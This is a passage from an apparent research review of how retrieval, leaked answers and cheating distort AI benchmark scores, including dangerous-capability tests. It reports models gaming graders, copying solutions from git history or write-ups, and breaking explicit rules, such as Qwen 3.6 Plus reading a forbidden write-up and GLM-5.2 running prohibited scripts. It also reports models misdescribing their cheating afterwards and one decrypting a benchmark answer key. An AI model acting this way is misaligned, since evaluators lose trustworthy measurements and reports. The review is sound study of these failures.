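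For most of these agents, the correction is under a point, much as Han and colleagues found. For Agents-A1 it is five points, because that agent encountered more leaks and relied on them more. Apodex-mini, which had leaks in 3.3% of runs, would have answered nearly all of the same questions without them. Pang and colleagues have an interest in the result because their own agent, which scored 61.6% with the safeguards on, ranks behind Agents-A1 before the correction and ahead of it afterwards. Still, the drops in overall scores are about as large as the leak rates and the drops on leaked runs imply.

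Anthropic met the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it reported a BrowseComp score of about 86.8% for a multi-agent setup, in which one agent delegated research to others that had search and code tools. In March, an improved check of the 1,266 questions flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran those 11 questions again. The model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

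If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, a drop nearly four times as large as the actual correction. Anthropic did use this harsher method for the best single-agent result. The improved check found three cases that an earlier one had missed, and Anthropic counted them as wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but the single-agent correction is probably too large for the cases it covers, because the model might have solved some of those questions on a second attempt. A rerun can make the correction too small, because it gives the model another try at only the flagged questions.

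How the model got some of its answers is more troubling than the size of the correction. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that the model detected it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and recovered the answer key. The entry's summary is AI-generated and gives little detail, but the behavior it describes is clearly different from coming across a leaked page while searching for a fact. Han and colleagues had warned in August 2025 that more capable agents might get past the simple protections benchmark publishers rely on.

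Agents had deliberately searched for tests before. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used language models to help inspect the logs. They found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. In coding and cybersecurity tests, agents can also look up a finished solution without finding a copy of the test.

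*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with regularly renewed questions, calls BrowseComp compromised because its answers have leaked into public data. This is a fair warning about future runs, but it would be too strong a judgment on the Opus 4.6 score, because the known leaks changed three of 1,266 answers.

### Traces left by earlier runs

Testing an agent can create further leaks. A full log of a run contains the question, every query the agent tried, the pages it read and its final answer. If researchers publish the log and a search engine indexes it, a later agent working on the same question may find it. The log is likely to closely match the later agent's searches, since it contains both the question's wording and the search terms another agent would think of. Pang and colleagues found that some of the agents they examined had reached the solution traces of earlier agents.

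*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) lists papers, leaderboards, logs and repeated evaluations among the ways BrowseComp's questions and answers have become more exposed. Finding an earlier agent's answer in a log doesn't always help, because that answer may be wrong. It helps much more if the log also records how the evaluator marked the answer, since the agent being tested can then see whether it was marked correct.

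Withholding logs would make contamination harder to find, because people also use logs to discover it. Han and colleagues warned that shared search logs could spread test data beyond its original source, but they published their complete logs so that others could audit the results. Kapoor and Stroebl released logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls for similar reasons. Publishing the list of retrieved addresses without the answers would permit some auditing at less risk, though it would not show whether the agent had used what it found.

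The traces also make scores from different dates hard to compare. A model tested on BrowseComp in late 2026 searched a web that contained far more discussion of the benchmark than it did in early 2025. Some of the newer model's advantage over a model tested in early 2025 may come from that. Rerunning the older model alongside the newer one, with the same search tool, fixes this.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

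The measured effect on the best-known tests is small, about half a point on Humanity's Last Exam for Perplexity's agents and a quarter of a point on BrowseComp for Claude Opus 4.6. This is far less than the tens of points that search itself can add. Han and colleagues concede that a contamination rate of 3% may matter only on the most difficult benchmarks, where small margins decide which model is ahead. Their example is the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, which a half-point change would not reverse.

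One reply is that averages hide large differences between tests. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks for shortcuts of all kinds. On a BrowseComp-style test, they flagged three of 300 runs, none of them for exposed answers. On Frontier Science, an OpenAI test meant to require independent scientific analysis, they flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs (67%), mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 had similar rates. The audit probably missed some cases, since it caught only 29 of the 38 copied solutions in a human-labeled sample.

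These agents found source papers, not answer keys, so this is search-time contamination only in a loose sense. It still raises the score, and by far more than half a point. The two models passed 494 of 960 attempts, or 51%. If every flagged pass would otherwise have failed, the rate would have been 17%. That assumption is extreme, because an agent might have solved some of those problems without the paper. Shao and colleagues also report that runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, against 0.403 for the rest. They describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but runs that found the paper may differ in other ways from runs that did not.

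The gains also differ between agents. The five in Pang and colleagues' table gained between 0.1 and 5.1 points, which is enough to change which of two similar agents looks better. Readers can't tell from an uncorrected score whether an agent gained a little or a lot.

The argument that contamination grows with capability has weaker support. Angulo and colleagues think that benchmarks become less valid as agents improve, because a more capable agent has more ways to retrieve an answer. But they warn that the apparent link may be partly selection bias, since only agentic tests produce logs detailed enough to reveal the behavior. Among Pang and colleagues' five agents, the one with the highest corrected score had the fewest leaks, and the one with the lowest corrected score had the most. A comparison of five differently trained agents can't settle the question, but this one shows no simple increase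 in leaks with capability.

Better agents can reach more leaked material, as the Opus 4.6 case suggests, but they can also answer more questions without it. Gemini Deep Research had a 60% leakage rate, but leakage could have raised its score by at most a few points. The risk is greatest on questions that a model can find the answers to but could not otherwise solve. Most new benchmarks fit this description because their developers choose questions that current models fail.

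A leaked answer makes a model look more capable than it is, so a low score can still support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The greater risk may be that a developer finds some contamination behind a worrying score and dismisses the whole result, when a rerun could show that the model didn't need the leak. A rerun showed this for eight of Anthropic's 11 flagged answers.

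## Agents that look up or bypass the intended solution

A search engine lets a model find answers that other people have put online. An agent with a command line can also download a newer version of the program it is repairing, read files the evaluator forgot to delete, or tamper with the software that grades its work. According to CAISI's *Background* to its late-2025 review of cheating, the ability to run code opens many new unintended ways to solve a task.

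Evaluators often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system or analyzes a file to find a secret string, the flag. Cybench is a set of 40 such tasks from past competitions for human hackers. Contestants and organizers have published write-ups for many of these tasks that explain the solution and sometimes include the flag. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix 500 software bugs, has a similar weakness because later versions of the software contain all the fixes.

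Sometimes the agent's copy of the project also contains the repair in its git history, which records changes to the code. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the later repair in this history, noticed that the code it was given lacked it, and wrote the same repair, including the explanatory comments.

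### Solution contamination and grader gaming

CAISI distinguishes two problems. In solution contamination, an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have, either from the internet or from the test environment. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o had to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader checked only for that.

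Some graders are even easier to bypass. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks. Its original grader ran inside the agent's own workspace. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) showed that a script could get full marks without touching the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

After solution contamination, the submitted repair or flag is genuine, but the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent could have produced it alone. The evaluator can find out by running the task again without the leak. Grader gaming requires a better grader, because the submitted work doesn't do what the task required.

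Researchers call both looking up and bypassing the intended solution cheating, but they disagree on whether cheating requires breaking a rule. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define it for CAISI as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, whether or not the model knew better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that break a task's rules or fall outside its scope. Shao and colleagues point out that an ordinary search can follow every rule and still invalidate a score. A cheating rate under CAISI's definition therefore mainly describes the test, while one under AISI's definition also indicates how well the model follows instructions.

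### CAISI's log review

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes how it searched its old evaluation logs for both problems. Three language models read each log alongside the intended solution and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. CAISI kept cases with an average rating of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every successful case.

Researchers found few cases of agents looking up or bypassing the intended solution. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved three tasks by looking up the flag or a walkthrough, and OpenAI's o3 solved one. Together these made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 found newer versions of the code in two of 498 tasks, and none of the other four models succeeded this way. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by gaming the tests, for example by disabling the check that was failing. Grader gaming was most common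 on CVE-Bench, where agents passed by crashing the server in 4.8% of logs.

These figures are lower bounds because the reviewing models could miss cases. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

### Cybench with and without a rule

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating on Cybench. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. Agents had a command line, tools for searching and opening web pages, and up to 30 minutes per task.

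The researchers ran every task under three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. In the standard prompt, they told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. In the severe prompt, they listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. They then audited all 1,518 runs using both a language-model judge and a program that looked for suspicious commands and searches, and humans reviewed unresolved disagreements. They excluded 23 runs because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without trying.

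They reported a pass rate, the share of tasks marked correct, and a solve rate, the share marked correct with no sign of cheating. The solve rate is meant to count tasks solved by the intended kind of work.

| Prompt | Runs with a cheating attempt | Pass rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

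The word "cheating" is misleading for the baseline. The baseline prompt let models use every tool, including web search, so a model that read a write-up broke no stated rule. But the researchers wanted to test whether the model could find and exploit the flaw itself, and reading a write-up bypassed that test.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate to cheating. But the solve rate treats every pass with a lookup as if the model would otherwise have failed, and results under the other prompts show that this is often wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline, only eight of them cleanly, but passed 20 under the standard prompt, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine. Both increases in clean passes exceed four tasks, the largest difference that the researchers warn may be due to chance.

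The auditors also counted a search for a write-up as cheating even if it returned nothing, so some of the passes they excluded may not have depended on the search. Comparing the baseline pass rate with the solve rate under the severe prompt, for the same 22 models, gives a better estimate of the inflation. The difference is about seven points, roughly half of the reported gap.

On a few tasks, though, lookups explain nearly all of the apparent success. Models passed three of the cryptography tasks 20 times under the baseline prompt, but none of those passes was clean. Under the other two prompts, they solved these tasks cleanly once in 129 attempts. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a web server. It then searched for the task by name and learned from a write-up that adding a slash to the address would bypass the filter.

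### When the rules forbid it

Rules reduced cheating in Dreadnode's study but did not end it. Under the severe prompt, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. One of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, found a write-up and reasoned that it should not read it, then read it about 80 messages later and used the answer.

Runs with web lookups fell from 161 under the baseline to 25 under the severe prompt, while runs in which an agent searched its own workspace for the flag or the evaluator's files rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt led some agents to search their workspace instead of the web. An increase of five runs is weak evidence for that, especially because each model tried each task only once per prompt.

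Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested rules without relying on a judge's opinion. They put the reference solution and tests for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in a folder the agent could open, and installed software that recorded every access. A file in the folder explained what the contents were for but did not forbid opening them.

With no further instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the solution or tests in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a rule against accessing solution or test files reduced it to zero. Instructions had much less effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rate rose from 47.7% with no instruction to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and told it not to read the contents. Under the same rule, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, reasoning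 that the rule prohibited only reading them.

The general warning is the most realistic of these prompts, because an evaluator who knew exactly what had leaked would remove it. Models accessed the leaked files more often on tasks that took them longer, so leaks may distort scores most on difficult tasks.

AISI measured how often models break the rules in its own cyber evaluations. These evaluations also hide flags in simulated systems, but each task has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat, for example by searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task or probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These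 rates are lower bounds on attempts, because AISI's automated monitor misses some. AISI also reviews runs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

When asked about their cheating afterward, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

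AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods matter a great deal. Five models are too few to rule out a trend, but a larger audit of software tests supports the same conclusion. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs and counted a violation only when there was evidence that an agent had deliberately exploited the test to gain credit. On SWE-Bench Pro, violations rose from 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, they rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

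Most of these violations used git history. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet, so the recent declines in violations may be due to tighter access restrictions as well as improved model behavior.

### How much of the score survives

As with leaked answer keys, frequent copying doesn't mean that most of a score is false. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8 on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the web. Its score was 87.1%, and would have been about 32% if it had failed all of those tasks without the lookup. When Cursor removed the git history, restricted internet access and reran the test, the score fell only to 73.0%.

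The model could therefore repair about three quarters of the bugs for which it had copied an answer, assuming that it could still repair the bugs it had fixed without copying. Dan and colleagues report a similar figure. One leading model had copied repairs from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

Even the remaining drop may not be entirely due to a lack of ability. Dan and colleagues found that the main problem with 141 of the 731 tasks was tests that required behavior, names or files missing from the instructions. Because such tests came from the original repair, a copy of that repair passes them, but a sound independent repair can fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the same fault in that benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently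 and found that 35.5% had tests narrow enough to reject many working repairs.

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, blocked internet access and removed the later git history. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It may have memorized some of the code fixes during training, since the projects are public, but it clearly did not need to look them up during the evaluation.

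The size of the drop varies between studies. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing future git history alone lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 57.5% to 50.6%. Jain restricted both the history and the web and found a drop of less than a point for the same model. The two studies used different agent software, which may affect how often an agent looks at the history. The prompt also matters, since the leak raised the scores of two Qwen models by 17 and 21 points when the prompt told agents to inspect git history.

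Sometimes an evaluator can't recover a usable score, as happened to METR (2026), an independent evaluator, with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

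| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done all of them, and gives an estimate far above the range that METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

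METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The SWE-Bench Pro reruns suggest that the usual method scores models too low on software repair, where models that copy a solution can often do the work themselves. The same correction may not apply to METR's tasks, which are different.

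### Why the rates differ so much

Published cheating rates range from 0.1% to more than 60%, partly because researchers count different things. In Dreadnode's baseline data, for example, models attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and 15.4% of all runs were passes that involved cheating. Only the last figure is comparable with CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench.

That still leaves a fifty-fold difference. A missing rule can't explain it, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its old Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up flags either. The tools probably explain some of it. CAISI's agents reached the web through a command line and Python, whereas Dreadnode's had a ready-made search tool. Dreadnode also tested newer models. CAISI counted only lookups that led to the solution, while Dreadnode excluded any pass with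 a suspicious search. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

Prompts help explain the gap between Dreadnode and AISI. Both counted attempts, and three models appear in both studies:

| Runs with a cheating attempt | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
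| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

On average, the three models attempted to cheat in 41% of Dreadnode's baseline runs. With a rule in place, the average fell to 20% under the standard prompt and 6% under the severe one. AISI's average was 12%, between those two rates. Dreadnode's figures for single models are imprecise because one task out of 23 changes the rate by 4.3 percentage points.

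### Would a real attacker look things up?

Real attackers read documentation, search for known flaws and download other people's exploit code. A test that forbids all of this could underestimate what attackers can do with a model's help. CAISI accepts that, for some tasks, full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

A Cybench write-up explains how to solve one particular puzzle, and its flag works only for that puzzle. An attacker trying to break into a company's network will rarely find a published solution for that network. A model that passes by copying the flag has shown that it can find a web page, which is little evidence of how it would do against a target nobody has written up. Information about a general technique, by contrast, would help against other targets too.

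Evaluators have tried to allow general research while ruling out looking up the solution. Dreadnode's auditors allowed searches for general attack methods and software documentation. CAISI saw agents make legitimate use of reference guides and a database of factored numbers, and it decided to allow software installation and a list of approved sites in its cyber tests. Its new CVE-Bench rules let agents download the target's source code but not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. This makes CVE-Bench a better test of writing exploits, but it leaves out the easier attack of using a public exploit on an unpatched server.

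The line between doing research and looking up the solution is not always clear. The write-up that Qwen 3.6 Plus read contained two inputs that produce the same output from a hashing function, which turns data into short codes. The pair came from published research by two cryptographers. If the model had found the same pair by searching for research on that function, Dreadnode's auditors would probably have counted the run as clean. Someone attacking a real system that used the function could have found the pair too.

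Some shortcuts also require hacking skill. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. An evaluator should not count such a run as solving the assigned task, but recording only "failed" would leave out evidence about what the model can do.

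## What documents, hints and tools add to a dangerous-capability score

Evaluators also help models on purpose, because someone misusing a model could give it the same help. They may put a scientific abstract in the prompt, describe the software flaw to attack, or connect the model to a browser. A document supplies facts the model may lack, a hint shortens the search for a starting point, and a tool lets the model look things up or test its attempts.

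### Biology questions with and without the abstract

What a document adds is easiest to see when the model does not already know the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They trained one more model on the full data for comparison. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back in the final phase.

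The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. EleutherAI, one of the labs behind the work, reports in its post *Deep Ignorance* that the best filters brought scores close to chance without notably damaging unrelated knowledge.

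They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They instructed it to write questions that experts could answer from memory and that nonexperts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

The filtered models scored close to chance when tested closed-book. In the open-book version, which supplied one abstract per question, they scored nearly as well as the model trained on the full data, so the abstract made up for almost everything the filter had removed, at least on this test. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

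The open-book version gave the model exactly the right abstract, which EleutherAI compares to retrieval with no noisy, misleading or conflicting results. A filtered model that had to run its own searches could do much worse, because it might not recognize the relevant paper. The questions were also simple, and a model that can answer a question about one abstract may not be able to combine ten papers or notice that a procedure will fail.

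O'Brien and colleagues caution that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably offers limited uplift. The design of the questions supports this, because a nonexpert with the abstract should find them trivial and would presumably have scored about as well as the model did. The open-book result is therefore good evidence that filtering does not stop a model from using text about a topic, but weak evidence that this ability would help anyone.

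The caveat is less convincing when the hard part is knowing what to search for or understanding the results. A model might choose better search terms than a novice, or explain a paper the novice couldn't follow. The open-book test measured neither skill, and both probably depend on the background knowledge that the filter removes. Only a comparison between people with and without the model could show how much this matters.

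The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of a dangerous topic becomes scrambled. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstract, every defense failed. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book and open-book tests would have concluded that the combined defense worked. That conclusion would have been wrong for the open-weight models in the study, because anyone who can download a model's parameters can also fine-tune it.

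The same result could help a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could train a filtered model for general use and give only vetted researchers access to a library of restricted papers.

### Why removed knowledge can return

A year before those experiments, *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model after training. It argued that unlearning cannot prevent people from using the model as if it still had that knowledge, because language models also learn from their prompts.

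In the paper's example, a developer wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The developer can remove the concept completely, but the model still needs to know what cats and stripes are to discuss other animals. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X a set of questions about the removed topic, the claim is that some prompt makes M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X).

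The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, because a model that had never encountered tigers could learn what they are from the same explanation. Filtered models are about as close to perfect unlearning as anyone has come in practice, so the open-book test was nearly a direct test of the argument, and its result fits. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

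The argument shows that a prompt can restore removed knowledge, but not how easily. One sentence can explain what a tiger is, while some dangerous skills might take hundreds of pages to explain or require know-how that nobody has written down. The more a user has to know to write the prompt, the less they need the model. With a search tool, the model can look for the missing explanation itself, so the user may not have to provide it.

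In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much forgotten knowledge a search tool restores. They used four methods to make a small model, Qwen-3-4B, forget facts about public figures, then tested each version alone and as an agent with external tools. The scores below measure how closely the answers match the reference text, so a lower score means more forgetting.

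| Version of the model | Alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 51.1 | 67.1 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 |
| Negative preference optimization | 44.6 | 68.6 |

With tools, every unlearned version scored higher than the original model had without them. This is the comparison that matters for the claim that people cannot get these facts from the model, and it refutes that claim.

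Tools also raised the original model's score by 16.9 points, so an unlearned model's gain from tools doesn't show that they undid the unlearning. The effect of unlearning is the gap between the two models under the same access rule. Refusal tuning lowered the score by 14.8 points without tools and by 7.1 with them, so tools removed about half of its effect. Negative preference optimization was similar, at 13.1 and 6.0. But gradient ascent lowered the score by 11.9 points without tools and 13.5 with them, and direct preference optimization by 6.6 and 7.5, so tools did not reduce the effect of those two methods.

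One possible reason for the difference is that some methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Refusal tuning teaches a model to decline, and the refusal-tuned version gained the most from tools. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a study of how retrieved documents affect safety, shows how this could happen. Documents on a dangerous topic sometimes led a model to give harmful information that it would normally withhold, even when the documents did not contain that information. The effect was clearest in a Qwen model, which replied only that the information was missing when it was given random documents instead.

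An evaluator can use the same comparison to test what a supplied document contributes. If the score rises when the document contains the answer but not when it only covers the topic, the model probably learned the fact from the document. If a document that only covers the topic also raises the score, the model probably knew the fact already, and its closed-book score was too low. O'Brien and colleagues had less reason to worry that their closed-book scores were too low, because their filtered models had seen little of the relevant text and had no safety training that would lead them to refuse.

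A tool can only restore facts that its sources contain. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, removed facts about invented authors from two models with 8 billion parameters. When they then added a search tool whose documents held none of those facts, scores on the removed facts fell further. Public figures are at the other extreme, because the web has many pages about them. Coverage of weapons-relevant facts varies between these extremes, so neither case shows how much a search tool would restore in general.

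Chen and colleagues also trained the unlearned models not to look up the forgotten facts. For the version with negative preference optimization, this cut the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its score without them. The score on related facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The training penalized risky searches as well as answers that revealed the facts, so it may have reduced the model's tendency to find and reveal them more than its ability to do so. Ruling out a dangerous capability in an open-weight model would require evidence that further fine-tuning does not reverse the change.

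### Hints about software flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, trigger it and turn it into something useful, such as control of the machine. A description of the flaw provides most of what is needed to find it and may help with the other two steps. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the program's maintainers don't know about it, and a one-day or N-day after it is disclosed. A disclosed flaw is still dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. A test that supplies a description therefore measures the ability to exploit known flaws, even if people read the score as general hacking ability.

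An early study suggested that an agent is much more likely to exploit a software flaw when given a description of it. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 published flaws in real software. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions. These figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five tries succeeded. On a single try with the description, GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time.

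Without the description, the GPT-4 agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited most of them. This makes Fang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them less certain.

The five tries may explain this. With a description, the agent knew about the flaw on every try. Without one, it may have found the flaw on only one of the five tries and so had only one chance to exploit it. At a success rate of 40%, it would then have exploited about two of the five flaws, and exploiting only one could easily be chance. The descriptions may also have helped with the exploit itself. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

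The agent also took about 24 actions per run with the description and 21 without it, so it seems not to have tried much harder when it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could hold was partly responsible, and they expected better planning to help. The 7% was therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-4 could have done without hints. The agent could also search the web, so it may have reached 87% partly by looking up published exploits for some of the flaws.

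*CyberGym* (2025) separates hints more finely. Its tasks come from past flaws in real software, and the agent has to write an input that makes the flawed version of a program crash but not the repaired one. There are four levels of help, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flawed program's source code |
| 1 | A written description of the flaw |
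| 2 | The record of a crash that the flaw caused |
| 3 | The fix and the repaired source code |

Level 1 is the standard test. The description can include the flaw's type, its cause and roughly where it is, so a level 1 score is weak evidence that a model could have found the flaw alone. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) considers level 1 the most realistic, because a developer who receives a bug report has the same information, and objects that levels 2 and 3 leak part of the solution. That is reasonable for a developer with a new report but wrong for an attacker who waits for the fix to be released and so has it too.

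Current models do well at level 1. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the 1,507 tasks. Ding and Wu then checked whether each successful input had triggered the flaw described in the task. Of the 1,286 passes, 89 had apparently triggered a different flaw, and there was too little evidence to judge another 10. Without those 99, the score falls to 78.8%. A language model helped with the review, and Ding and Wu note that their verdicts still need independent validation.

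The lower figure better measures whether a model can use a description to reproduce a known flaw. For a safety claim, the 89 other crashes should not simply count as failures, because a model that crashes a program in an unintended way has still found a way to crash it. Marking can also depend heavily on the description, because without one there is no intended flaw to compare these crashes with.

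A crash also falls far short of a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in June, tested both stages. The researchers gave Claude models 18 recent security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the core of Windows. The agents worked offline, with the models' safeguards turned off.

For Firefox, an agent received the source code changes, the affected component, a severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the developers' own test for the bug and withheld the advisory. For Windows, whose source code is not public, the agent received both compiled versions, an automatic comparison between them, a reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public advisory. An attacker would have all of these Windows materials on the day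 Microsoft released the fix. Each model had three tries per flaw on Windows and three per flaw at each stage on Firefox.

| | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was slightly ahead at causing crashes, where the fix helps most because it shows which code to examine, and far ahead at turning crashes into exploits, where the fix helps less. A test that stopped at the crash, as CyberGym does, would not have measured most of the difference between the two models.

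The Firefox crash counts may be slightly too high. The grader accepted any input that crashed the old version but not the new one, and Xiao and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the model had triggered the intended flaw. Ding and Wu found that about 7% of the passes under the same kind of check involved a different flaw. At that rate, about one of Mythos Preview's 14 crashes would be unrelated to the fix. In the Windows test, a second model also reran each attack and tried to rule out unrelated crashes.

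Every run included the fix, so the study does not measure how much the fix helped. The exploits should still count even though the models had this hint, because attackers get the same hint whenever a company publishes a fix, and many users take days or weeks to install it. The hint makes the score invalid only as evidence about zero-days.

### Finding flaws that nobody has described

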